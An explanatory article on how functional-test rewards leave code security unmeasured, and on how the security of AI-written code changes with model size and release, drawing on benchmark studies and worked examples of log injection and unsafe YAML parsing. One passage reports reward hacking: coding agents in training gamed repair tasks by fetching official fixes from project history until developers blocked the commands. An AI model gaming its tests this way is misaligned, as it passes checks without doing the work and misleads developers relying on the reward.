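# Output qualities that functional tests do not reward, and how they change as AI models scale

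## What do functional tests reward, and what do they leave out?

A large language model is a program that generates text, including computer code. To judge its output on code and mathematics, developers rely mostly on functional tests, which automatically check that the output does what the user asked. A test may run a program on sample inputs and check that it returns the right values, or compare a final answer with a known solution. Developers use the results as the reward during training, and leaderboards use them to rank the trained model.

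People want more from software than correct output. ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality, lists security, maintainability (how easily programmers can later change the code) and performance efficiency alongside functional correctness. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 109 papers on these other characteristics and noted that HumanEval and SWE-bench, two standard coding benchmarks, offer little help in assessing them. Similarly, when a question has a single right answer, checking only that answer gives a lucky guess the same mark as a sound derivation, and "I don't know" the same zero as a confident mistake.

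Functional tests and other benchmarks or rewards don't reward security, maintainability or honesty about uncertainty unless they score them. Only measurement can show whether these qualities change as models advance, and the answer depends a good deal on what is measured.

### How test results become a reward

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it better predicts each next fragment of a huge body of human-written text and code. This objective does not reward code for being secure. The model learns to continue a file the way people usually continue similar files, so it learns their careless habits too.

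Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, using worked examples, human preferences or rewards. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents one such process at Amazon in unusual detail. The team put a public pretrained model with 106 billion parameters through eight stages. The first trained it to imitate about nine million example conversations and problem solutions. Most of the later stages used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

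In the coding stage, Chang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to 29,405 programming problems they had collected, each with its own tests. The model wrote 64 programs for each problem, and each program ran against up to 50 tests. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed them all and 0 otherwise. Training then raised the probability of programs that scored above the average for their problem and lowered the probability of the rest. When all 64 programs received the same reward, the model learned nothing from that problem. Over this stage, the model's first-attempt success rate on LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark, rose from 68.6% to 75.9%.

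Suppose two of those 64 programs pass every test, but one has a security hole. Both receive a reward of 1. Secure and insecure programs earn different rewards on average only to the extent that one kind happens to pass the tests more often.

Developers rely on functional tests, despite the crude signal, because a computer can run millions of them without human involvement and few people dispute the results. The main alternative is a learned reward model, which scores outputs by predicting which ones people or other judges would prefer. A model in training can learn to produce outputs that the reward model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking. The Chinese company DeepSeek explained in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it used fixed rules wherever it could, because they resist manipulation, and kept the learned reward model for tasks such as creative writing. For *DeepSeek-R1*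 (2025), it stopped using learned reward models for reasoning tasks. Chang and colleagues also tried to limit reward hacking, by leaving preference training until last so that the model had the least time to exploit the reward that was easiest to hack.

Tests can also be used at large scale. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 software repair tasks. The developers made many of these by planting bugs in working projects, and they kept a bug only if the project's existing tests failed with it and passed without it. The report calls unit tests "a reliable and scalable learning signal".

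Coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands over many steps, found a way to game the tests, though this is hard to do. They learned to fetch the official fix from the project's online history, until the developers blocked the commands. The Qwen Team also rewarded security in places, with tasks that call for secure code and tests that cover it. Security is therefore unrewarded under some training recipes and partly rewarded under others. Amazon's coding stage gave it little chance to matter, because the stage was built largely from contest problems about algorithms.

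### A function that works and is insecure

The following Python function adds a message from a user to a log file, the running record that administrators consult when something goes wrong.

```python
def log_message(path, timestamp, msg):
    with open(path, "a") as f:
        f.write(f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}\n")
```

A functional test might pass in the message `hello` and check that the file now contains `[09:00] Received: hello`. It does, and it will do so for any ordinary message. Now an attacker sends a message with a line break in the middle, followed by text that imitates a log entry. The file then reads:

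```
[09:00] Received: hello
[09:01] Received: admin password changed
```

The second event never happened. This weakness is number 117 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software weakness that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE's *CWE-117* warns that attackers can use forged entries to cover their tracks or to implicate somebody else. The repair takes one extra line before the write:

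```python
    msg = msg.replace("\r", "\\r").replace("\n", "\\n")
```

An attempted forgery now shows up as a visible `\n` inside a single entry, much like the sample output in the Open Source Security Foundation's Python guide (OpenSSF, *CWE 117*). Both versions of the function pass the functional test. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) inspected programs by models from several companies and found the same unsafe construction, which writes the message to the log unchanged.

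### How static analysis and security tests can disagree

Static analysis searches source code for faults without running it. According to MITRE, a typical tool models how data moves through a program and looks for a path from a source, where outside input arrives, to a sink, such as a log file. A security test runs the program on an attack input and observes what happens. A test of the logging function would send it a message containing a line break and count the lines in the log file.

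Static analysis takes little effort and can handle large amounts of code, but it finds only what its rules describe. OpenSSF's guide lists a rule for log injection in the tool CodeQL but none in Bandit, a popular tool for Python. Rules can also make mistakes. In *CWEval*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) examined a CodeQL rule for careless checks on web addresses, which looks for particular operations such as `startswith`. The rule missed two insecure programs that were written slightly differently and flagged a secure one.

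A tool can make many of these errors and still produce an accurate total. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), trained reviewers checked 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, each for the one weakness its task was about. They judged 61% of the programs secure. Semgrep classified 60% as secure, but its verdict matched the reviewers' on only 65% of individual programs. The totals were close because its false alarms and misses roughly cancelled out. CodeQL classified 80% as secure and caught about a third of the vulnerable programs.

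Running code reveals some vulnerabilities that static analysis misses. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) had an AI agent search for and attack vulnerabilities in 654 Python files that neither Bandit nor Semgrep had flagged. The agent obtained at least partial evidence of a working exploit in 95 files, about one in seven. The files came from collections of security-sensitive and deliberately vulnerable code, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary software, but the result shows that a clean scan is weak evidence of safety.

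Security tests also have gaps, because they cover only the attacks their author thought of, and writing them takes skill. Peng and colleagues' benchmark, CWEval, has 119 tasks across 31 weaknesses and five programming languages, so some weaknesses are covered by only one or two tasks. Every task has both a functional test and a security test. This pairing matters because a program that does nothing would pass if there were only a security test. Each task also comes with one reference solution that passes both tests and another that passes only the functional test, which together show that the vulnerability is real and can be fixed without breaking the program.

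### Three measures and three different trends

With both tests in hand, researchers can calculate several rates. Let F be the share of programs that pass the functional test and S the share that pass the functional and the security test together. Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter, but Not Safer*, introduced two measures that combine them:

- functionality-security gap = F − S
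- conditional vulnerability rate = (F − S) / F

The gap is the share of all attempts that work but are insecure. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that are insecure. The gap equals F, the share of all attempts that work, multiplied by the conditional vulnerability rate.

Take an old model and a new one, each of which writes 100 programs.

| | Old model | New model |
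|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 60 | 90 |
| Working and secure programs | 30 | 45 |
| Secure-and-working rate (S) | 30% | 45% |
| Functionality-security gap | 30 points | 45 points |
| Conditional vulnerability rate | 50% | 50% |

S and the gap have both grown by half, while the conditional vulnerability rate has not changed, so a report could correctly describe security as better, worse or unchanged depending on which measure it uses. To hold the gap at 30 points, the new model would have to make 60 of its 90 working programs secure, which would cut its conditional vulnerability rate to 33%. A flat gap may therefore sound like stagnation, but it is an improvement when functionality is rising.

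Which of these measures to use should depend on what the developer does with the programs. A developer who discards programs that fail the functional tests and ships the rest will ship vulnerable ones at the conditional vulnerability rate. A developer who can also run a security test cares more about S, because it measures how often an attempt produces a usable program.

Published results contain the same ambiguity. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's gap on CWEval narrowed only slightly, from about 31 points to 28, while its secure-and-working rate rose from about 38% to 66%. Averaging over models can also make results look flat. The security company Veracode, in *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026), reports an unchanged failure rate and an average pass rate of 56%, but the best model in its sample reached 68% and more than half of the models scored between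 50% and 53%.

The number of attempts matters too. If a model writes n programs for a task and c of them pass, the chance that a random selection of k programs includes at least one that passes is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging this over all the tasks gives F or S for k attempts. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-4o had a gap of about 31 points with one attempt per task and 23 points with fifty. At fifty attempts the gap has a different meaning: it counts tasks on which the model produced a working program somewhere in the fifty but never a secure one.

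### What a model can do and what it does by default

When a prompt does not mention security, a single attempt shows the model's default behaviour, which is what most users get. Peng and colleagues designed CWEval to measure this behaviour, and kept even words like "safe" out of variable names so that the task would resemble a request from somebody who had not thought about attacks. Fifty attempts give some indication of the model's ability to write secure code, which is separate from its default behaviour. But one secure program in fifty may be luck, and the user still needs a security test to identify it.

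A more direct approach is to ask the model for secure code. Peng and colleagues added one instruction to the prompt, "Your code should be secure and should NOT contain any vulnerability". With ten attempts per task, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of secure, working code rose from 56% to 66%. Gemini 1.5 Flash gained about a point. Llama 3.1 70B lost nearly three points when it had a single attempt, because it wrote fewer working programs. These models date from 2024, so the figures are out of date, but they show that the instruction corrected some of the models' default insecurity and left most of it in place.

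*Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) reports a similar pattern in eight newer models. Their code was vulnerable in 66% of cases when the requirements were ambiguous and in 52% when the task explicitly put security in conflict with functionality. This comparison is looser because it is between different scenarios.

### What "scale" means

Claims about scale can refer to a model's size (its number of parameters), the computation used to train it, or its place in a line of releases. Peng and colleagues varied size by comparing versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The Qwen Team varied training computation by giving a model increasing amounts of text before post-training. The model's scores on software tasks rose with more training, as long as the agent software around it stayed the same.

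Most long-run studies of security compare releases, which can differ in many ways at once. DeepSeek V3 and V3.2 have the same 671 billion parameters, while V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered immediately, while its successors reason at length first. Santos de Moura and colleagues accept such differences as part of what a developer gets with an upgrade. Cannavale and colleagues tried to limit them by keeping three of their four Llama models at 70 billion parameters and switching off extended reasoning in GPT-5.2. Neither approach can isolate the effect of size or of training computation, because a difference between two releases could come from anything the company changed.

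## Have larger and newer models become better at writing secure code?

Newer models write secure, working code more often than their predecessors on CWEval, the benchmark that pairs functional tests with security tests. But the average score has hardly changed since 2023 on a different set of tasks, which the security company Veracode grades by static analysis. Larger models have a modest, inconsistent advantage over smaller ones of the same generation.

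### Veracode's flat average

Veracode built 80 tasks, each a single function with part of its body replaced by a comment describing what the missing code should do, such as fetching a user's record from a database. The model writes the missing code. Every task has at least one secure solution and one insecure one, and the prompt does not mention security. The tasks cover four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses: SQL injection, in which an attacker's input alters a database query; cross-site scripting, in which the input runs as code in another user's browser; log injection; and weak encryption. Veracode then runs its own static analysis tool on the completed function.

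Veracode's first *GenAI Code Security Report*, from July 2025, tested more than 100 models and found secure code in 55% of cases. The 2026 report gives an average of 56%, even though almost every program now compiles. Model size made little difference. Models with more than 100 billion parameters averaged 53%, while those with 20 to 100 billion and those with fewer both averaged 51%.

Veracode sells code scanning, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that AI-written code needs scanning. Its results are still worth taking seriously because it describes its method openly and independent researchers have confirmed its most negative finding, that models almost never prevent log injection without being asked to.

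However, the averages hide some change. The 56% matches the mean score of the eleven newest models. The averages by language work out to about 52%, compared with 51% in the first report, but they appear to include every model since 2023. An average that includes all the old models changes slowly regardless of how the new ones score. The averages by size have the same problem.

The choice of weaknesses also keeps scores near 50%. Models avoid weak encryption and SQL injection more than 80% of the time, but avoid cross-site scripting and log injection only about 15% of the time or less. A model that always avoided the first two and never avoided the last two would score exactly 50%. Most of the newest models score just above that, and they cannot score much higher until they avoid cross-site scripting and log injection more often.

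OpenAI's models are the main exception. Veracode's October 2025 update, *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025), reported scores of 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5, up from between 50% and 60% for OpenAI's earlier models. GPT-5.5 had the highest score in 2026, at 68%. The four-point drop from GPT-5 Mini's score is about three tasks on an 80-task test, so it is weak evidence of a decline, but it shows no further progress either.

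### Two studies that run the code

Cannavale and colleagues tested four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on CWEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers measured the functionality-security gap at ten attempts.

The gap narrowed by about 22 points from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2, and by about 13 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Llama's gap narrowed by 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. In the last model of each series, the gap was 10 points for GPT, 18 for Claude and 25 for Llama.

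Cannavale and colleagues call the improvement in GPT and Claude marginal and put it at about 5 points, but that figure covers only the step from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. GPT's gap narrowed more than four times as much over the whole series, so the study's title, *Smarter, but Not Safer*, fits Llama much better than GPT or Claude.

Two of the models complicate the comparison. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which may understate how secure its code is when it reasons first. They also lacked the hardware for the largest Llama 4, so they used Llama 4 Scout, which is newer than the three earlier Llama models but smaller, using 17 billion parameters at a time instead of 70 billion. Those three models showed no clear improvement, though, so Scout's size cannot explain all of Llama's stagnation.

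Santos de Moura and colleagues repeated the earlier study in October 2026 on a much larger scale, with 32 models from seven families and 100 programs per task, or 380,800 programs in all. They left out Claude and Llama, which that study had covered, and added five families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In every family, the newest flagship wrote secure, working code on a single attempt more often than the first flagship did. The gap remained in every family, ranging at one attempt from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

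The table shows the percentage-point change in each family's gap between its first and newest flagships. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Family | Models | One attempt | Fifty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek | V3 to V4 Pro | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | M2.1 to M3 | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3 to Qwen 3.5 | −5.0 | −3.3* |
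| Z.ai | GLM 4.5 to GLM 5.2 | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 to Kimi K2.7 Code | −3.7 | no clear change* |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.7* | −10.7 |

The table is a poor guide to which company is improving fastest, because OpenAI's models span 26 months and MiniMax's span less than six.

Google's gap barely changed at one attempt because the share of Gemini's programs that worked also rose, from 69% to 94%. Among working programs, the insecure share fell from about 45% to 30% for Google and from 38% to between 13% and 16% for OpenAI. A developer who accepts any working program would therefore have ended up with noticeably fewer vulnerabilities after upgrading in either family, though still many.

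Progress was also uneven from one version to the next. Nearly all of OpenAI's improvement came with GPT-5, whose gap was 20.5 points narrower than GPT-4o's. GPT-5.6 Sol, released almost a year later, did not narrow it further. Veracode's scores for OpenAI also jumped at GPT-5 and then leveled off. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that Santos de Moura and colleagues examined closely. At fifty attempts, the gaps for Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot all widened between their first and middle versions before narrowing again.

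Security also depends on the programming language. Of the five languages in CWEval, C had the highest share of programs that worked but were insecure in 27 of the 32 models, and it improved least in four model families. Santos de Moura and colleagues attribute part of this to missing library functions. Python and Go can make text safe for a web page with a single call, but in C the model has to write that function itself and usually doesn't.

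### Why the results disagree

The most direct comparison is for Claude Sonnet, because both Veracode and Cannavale et al. tested the same four versions. In Veracode's test, the versions scored 51%, 51%, 53% and 50%, in order of release. In Cannavale et al.'s test on CWEval, their gap narrowed by 13 points. Because the models were the same, this difference must come from the tasks, the grading or how the researchers calculated the results.

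The two studies differ partly because they test different tasks. One of Claude's largest gains on CWEval was on path traversal, in which an attacker supplies a file name that leads outside the permitted folder. The share of working programs with this weakness fell from 99% to 44%. Veracode deliberately left out a closely related weakness, reasoning that a model cannot know which paths an application is supposed to allow. In both studies, models still almost always failed to prevent log injection, which makes up a quarter of Veracode's test.

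CWEval's task descriptions also give the model more information than Veracode's do. Peng and colleagues required every task either to involve an obviously risky operation or to state where the input comes from. Veracode's tasks show one function in isolation, and the company acknowledges that the model may be unable to tell which variables an attacker could control. Some of the failures Veracode records may therefore result partly from missing information.

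Task selection does not fully explain the difference between the two tests' results, because both include cross-site scripting. On CWEval, the share of Claude's working programs with this weakness fell from 100% to zero, while Veracode's average pass rate across all models remains around 15%. CWEval has about four tasks per weakness, so a change in one coding habit can move its result from one extreme to the other. Veracode is less sensitive to such changes because it has 20 tasks per weakness.

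The studies also grade programs differently. Veracode checks that a program compiles but not that it works, although it inspected a sample by hand and found that programs were very rarely secure only because they didn't work. Static analysis and security tests can also give different results for the same program. Neither Veracode nor the CWEval studies ran both, so the size of this effect is unknown.

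The number of attempts matters less. Cannavale and colleagues reported the gap at ten attempts and Veracode scored one completion per task, but Santos de Moura and colleagues found improvement even with one attempt.

A more serious doubt about the CWEval results is that newer models may have seen the benchmark and its reference solutions in training, because both have been public since January 2025. This would exaggerate the models' progress. Santos de Moura and colleagues point out that it cannot explain the weaknesses that persist. The published solutions include a secure way to write a log entry, yet almost every model still leaves out the necessary step. The models therefore seem unlikely to have memorised the secure answers wholesale, though their scores may still be somewhat inflated.

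CWEval provides better evidence than Veracode on whether models have improved at all, because it runs the code, checks that it works and covers many more weaknesses. Veracode's results show that the improvement is uneven, so a company whose software mostly writes logs and displays user input in web pages may have gained almost nothing.

### Flagship and compact models

Companies often sell a smaller, cheaper model alongside their flagship. Comparing the two is a better test of the effect of size than comparing releases, because the company is the same and the release dates are usually close. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared eleven such pairs at one attempt and at fifty, making 22 comparisons. The difference was not statistically significant in 13 of them. In eight of the other nine, the smaller model had the wider gap, by four to ten points.

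The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose gap at one attempt was about five points narrower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Google released Flash six months after Pro, which may explain the difference.

The cleanest comparison is between two models that DeepSeek released on the same day, V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and V4 Flash (284 billion), both of which the researchers ran without reasoning. On a single attempt, V4 Flash wrote nearly as many working programs as V4 Pro, but its gap was about six points wider. A developer who compared them only on functional tests would see little reason to pay for the larger model.

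Comparing Z.ai's two models shows how the choice of measure can mislead. GLM 4.7 Flash, with 30 billion parameters, had almost the same gap as GLM 4.7, with 355 billion. Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that the small model is weaker overall but not specifically less secure. But fewer of its programs worked, so its conditional vulnerability rate is higher.

Veracode's individual scores from October 2025 also suggest a modest benefit from size, which its averages by size class obscure:

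| Family | Smaller models | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 20B: 57% | 120B: 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash: 51% | Pro: 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | Nano: 52% | GPT-4.1: 59% |
| GPT-5 | Nano: 65%, Mini: 72% | GPT-5: 70% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 30B: 50% | 480B: 50% |

In three of the five families, the largest model leads by seven or eight points, and in the other two it scores no higher than the best smaller model. Veracode's size classes group models from different companies and years, which can easily hide such a difference. The sizes of many proprietary models are also secret, so any classification of them is uncertain.

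### Size within a single generation

A compact model can differ from the same company's flagship in more than size, and the differences are hard to identify when the company discloses little about either model. Open-weight model families allow a closer comparison because developers often train their different sizes in a similar way. Peng and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 on CWEval, with one attempt per task. The last column shows the conditional vulnerability rate.

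| Parameters | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 52.6% | 26.5% | 50% |
| 70 billion | 71.8% | 39.6% | 45% |
| 405 billion | 69.3% | 36.2% | 48% |

The 70-billion-parameter model wrote secure, working code far more often than the smallest model, but mainly because more of its programs worked. The share of working programs with a vulnerability fell only from 50% to 45%, and it rose again at 405 billion parameters. With fifty attempts, the three models performed similarly, finding a secure solution on 60%, 62% and 64% of tasks. Peng and colleagues also compared larger and smaller versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5. In each pair, the share of working programs with a vulnerability was one to five percentage points lower for the larger model.

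*DualGauge* (2025) reports a similar pattern on Python tasks with both kinds of test. As Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the rate of working programs rose steeply, while the rate of programs that were both working and secure rose less and then levelled off. In Google's Gemma 3 family, both rates peaked at 12 billion parameters and were flat or slightly lower at 27 billion.

*A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result for large models. The researchers took 40 open-source web projects, each with a documented vulnerability, removed the vulnerable code and asked models to replace it. Disguised variants brought the total to 120 tasks. A model earned a quality point if its code merged into the project and passed basic checks, and a security point if static analysis rules written for that vulnerability then raised fewer alerts than they had on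 the original code.

For Qwen2.5-Coder, the quality score rose from 53% to 65% between 7 and 32 billion parameters, while the security score fell from 41% to 31%. For the Qwen3 models that answer without reasoning, security rose from 32% at 4 billion parameters to 48% at 235 billion, but quality rose faster, from 49% to 82%. Code that does not merge cannot earn a security point, so dividing security by quality gives roughly the share of usable code that was secure. For these Qwen3 models, that share fell from 65% to 59%.

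These figures call for some caution because Lian and colleagues had no functional tests. Code that merges but leaves out the risky operation can count as secure. Weak models may well write such code more often, which would make small models look more secure in this comparison than they are.

The same objection applies to *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), which compared the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of CodeLlama to isolate the effect of size. The study used CodeQL to check the code for the weakness each task was designed to provoke. The larger model's code was vulnerable less often on two benchmarks (6.0% against 9.8%, and 9.9% against 19.0%) and more often on the third (17.8% against 12.8%). On the first two benchmarks, GPT-4o's code was vulnerable about twice as often as that of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo solves far fewer ordinary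 coding problems, so some of its apparent safety may come from code that does not work.

A model's family can affect the security of its code more than its size does. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder beat the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss on CWEval's JavaScript and Go tasks. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) plots vulnerability against size for open-weight models from several families and finds only a weak trend when the prompts are clear and complete. It warns that such plots mix the effect of size with differences in architecture and training data.

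Size may matter so little partly because even small models can write secure code when told what to guard against. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested six models in C++ and Java. With a general request for secure code, Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters performed about equally, and the average across all six models was 53%. The researchers then had another model predict the likely weaknesses in each task and added guidance about them to the prompt. The average rose to 93%, and the 8-billion-parameter model exceeded 94% in both languages, which left little room for larger models to do better.

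### Separating size from other changes

Santos de Moura and colleagues' results allow a rough check on how much of the progress between releases came from model size, because some open-weight families kept the same number of parameters for one or more releases.

DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax each released a second version the same size as the first, then a third roughly twice as large. At one attempt, the gap did not change significantly with the second versions, but it narrowed by 9, 5 and 6 points respectively with the third. The larger size may have helped, but these models were also the newest. Models can evidently improve without more parameters. Moonshot's gap narrowed by 4 points while its models stayed at one trillion parameters, and at fifty attempts, DeepSeek's gap narrowed by 11 points between V3 and V3.2, which are the same size.

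Reasoning is another possible explanation, since OpenAI and Google both introduced it partway through the period. In Veracode's data, reasoning models average 56% and non-reasoning models 51%. GPT-5 scored 70%, while GPT-5-chat, a non-reasoning version, scored 52%. Veracode suggests that reasoning acts as a kind of internal code review.

Reasoning cannot be the whole explanation either. All the DeepSeek models in the CWEval study ran without reasoning, yet their gap at one attempt still narrowed by 9 points. GPT-5.2 had a 14-point gap at one attempt with reasoning switched off, close to the 13-point gap of GPT-5.6 Sol, which did reason. Lian and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of Qwen3 became less secure as they grew, from 34% at 4 billion parameters to 25% at 235 billion.

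Veracode also hypothesizes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on security exercises or on examples of careful reasoning about security. OpenAI had reported GPT-5's results in hacking competitions, which suggests that the company was paying attention to such skills. If the hypothesis is right, security improved because OpenAI's training rewarded it, at least indirectly, and not because of scale.

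## Do coding agents write secure software when nobody asks for security?

The benchmarks described so far mostly grade a model's first attempt at a short piece of code. Coding agents can run and revise what they write, so they have more opportunities to notice a security hole. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six current agents on tasks that never mention security. Most of the programs worked, but roughly three quarters of the working ones contained the vulnerability the researchers were looking for.

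### How the benchmark works

The benchmark starts from 150 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 come from public records of flaws in open-source projects. Security experts built the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their own companies' code. The researchers deleted the code around each flaw and asked an agent to write it again, at three scopes:

- **Function:** the agent fills in one or more missing functions, 155 lines on average.
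- **File:** it rewrites whole source files, 1,782 lines on average.
- **Repository:** it rebuilds a large part of the project, 4,120 lines on average. In 68 of the 150 cases this was the entire project.

This produces 450 tasks in seven programming languages. Each has a specification that describes what the code must do but doesn't mention attacks. An AI agent drafted the specifications without seeing the fix. A second agent, which did see it, rewrote any clause that revealed the fix or required the vulnerable design. Five security experts then reviewed the result.

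Hidden functional and security tests grade the finished code. The experts wrote new tests for the public vulnerabilities, partly because adding a comment to the code was enough to pass some of the original tests. The agents had one attempt per task, up to 500 turns (steps of reading, writing or running something) and no internet access.

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working programs | Secure at all three scopes |
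|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% | 2.0% |

Claude Fable 5 wrote secure code for 113 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol for 111, effectively a tie. Kimi K3 scored highest on the functional tests but wrote the least secure code of the six models.

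These rates are far worse than those on CWEval, where only about 15% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs were insecure. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. CWEval's tasks are short and make the risk fairly obvious. Wu and colleagues chose flaws that human developers had introduced, and for the public ones they favoured large projects and fixes that touched many lines. The 72% is therefore a failure rate on tasks chosen because human developers had introduced a flaw, and is weak evidence of how much agent-written software is vulnerable overall.

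Agents do much better on other tasks. On *SecRepoBench*, where agents fill in the missing part of a half-written feature, an agent running OpenAI's older o3 model wrote working code 76.4% of the time and code that was also secure 53.5% of the time. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two agents build an ordinary web application, with logins and file uploads, and left the choice of security settings to them. Each agent met about 84% of the basic security requirements. The study covered only 12 sessions, and an application that meets 84% of its requirements can still be easy to attack through the ones it misses.

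Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-Max, a model from Alibaba's Qwen Team, where several of them work, including the corresponding author. The team also supplied the computing power, and the model helped to write the tests and drafted and reviewed the specifications. The researchers see no sign that this helped it, because it came third on both measures. That is weak evidence, since nobody knows where it would have ranked otherwise. The ties matter for the ranking, but hardly for the main finding, which holds for all six models.

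### A settings import that works and is insecure

One of the Java tasks uses a program that stores settings for other software. The program can export the settings as a ZIP archive of files in YAML, a common text format, and import them again. The researchers removed the source file that handles the export and import. The specification says that the text of each imported file "is parsed as YAML into a mapping" and leaves the choice of parser to the agent.

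Kimi K3 read the specification and eleven other files, then wrote a 207-line replacement. The important line calls a standard Java library:

```java
new Yaml().load(text)
```

By default, this library obeys special tags in the file that tell it to create Java objects of any type. An attacker can upload an archive with a tag that names, for example, the class for writing files, and the server will create a file of the attacker's choosing. The secure version configures the parser to accept plain data only:

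```java
new Yaml(new SafeConstructor()).load(text)
```

Kimi K3 wrote its own tests and found that the code would report success on a corrupt archive without importing anything. It fixed this, added more tests and submitted the code once all 33 checks passed. None of its checks used a malicious file. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe parser. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro made the same mistake as Kimi K3, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's file also did not compile.

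### Why more turns did not help

Claude Fable 5 used the fewest turns per task and secured the most tasks. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 used about twice as many turns and secured fewer tasks. Comparing different models is weak evidence, because a stronger model may simply need fewer steps. Wu and colleagues' comparison of solutions by the same model at the same scope is more informative. Secure solutions generally took about as many turns as working but vulnerable ones, but Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 spent noticeably longer on their secure repository solutions.

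The YAML task suggests why. The secure and insecure versions differ by one argument, which the agent either includes or omits when it writes the line. It spends later turns building the program and checking it against the specification, and an insecure parser passes all of those checks. Extra turns would help only if the agent spent them attacking its own code.

### Why larger tasks were not less secure

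Every model's functional success rate fell as the tasks grew in scope, but the share of code that was both working and secure showed no common pattern. From the function tasks to the repository tasks, that share rose from 20.0% to 30.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 22.0% to 26.7% for Claude Fable 5. It changed by less than three points for Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate fell from 22.7% at the function scope to 16.0% at the repository scope, although Wu and colleagues describe the rate as flat or rising for every model. DeepSeek's rate fell because more of its programs were broken. The share of its working programs that were secure barely changed, from about 27% to 26%.

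A fairer comparison uses only the 52 vulnerabilities for which all six models produced working code at every scope. On these, the share of code that was secure rose from function scope to repository scope for four models and fell for two. Only GPT-5.6 Sol's share changed much, rising from 23% to 42%. This suggests that larger scope did not make working code less secure.

Wu and colleagues suggest that existing code can steer an agent towards the original mistake when it fills a gap in a project, because the surrounding code was written to fit the vulnerable version. An agent that rebuilds the whole module decides for itself how data moves through it and where to check that data. Memory can also lead an agent to repeat the mistake. The experts who examined 120 failed attempts found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original open-source code from memory, including its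 vulnerability.

### What one sentence about security changed

Wu and colleagues then ran four of the models on all 450 tasks again. In one sentence added to each task, they asked the agent to meet the functional requirements "while also being secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities", without saying what kind of vulnerability to look for or where.

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working programs |
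|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% | 72% → 47% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% | 76% → 56% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% | 75% → 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% | 76% → 73% |

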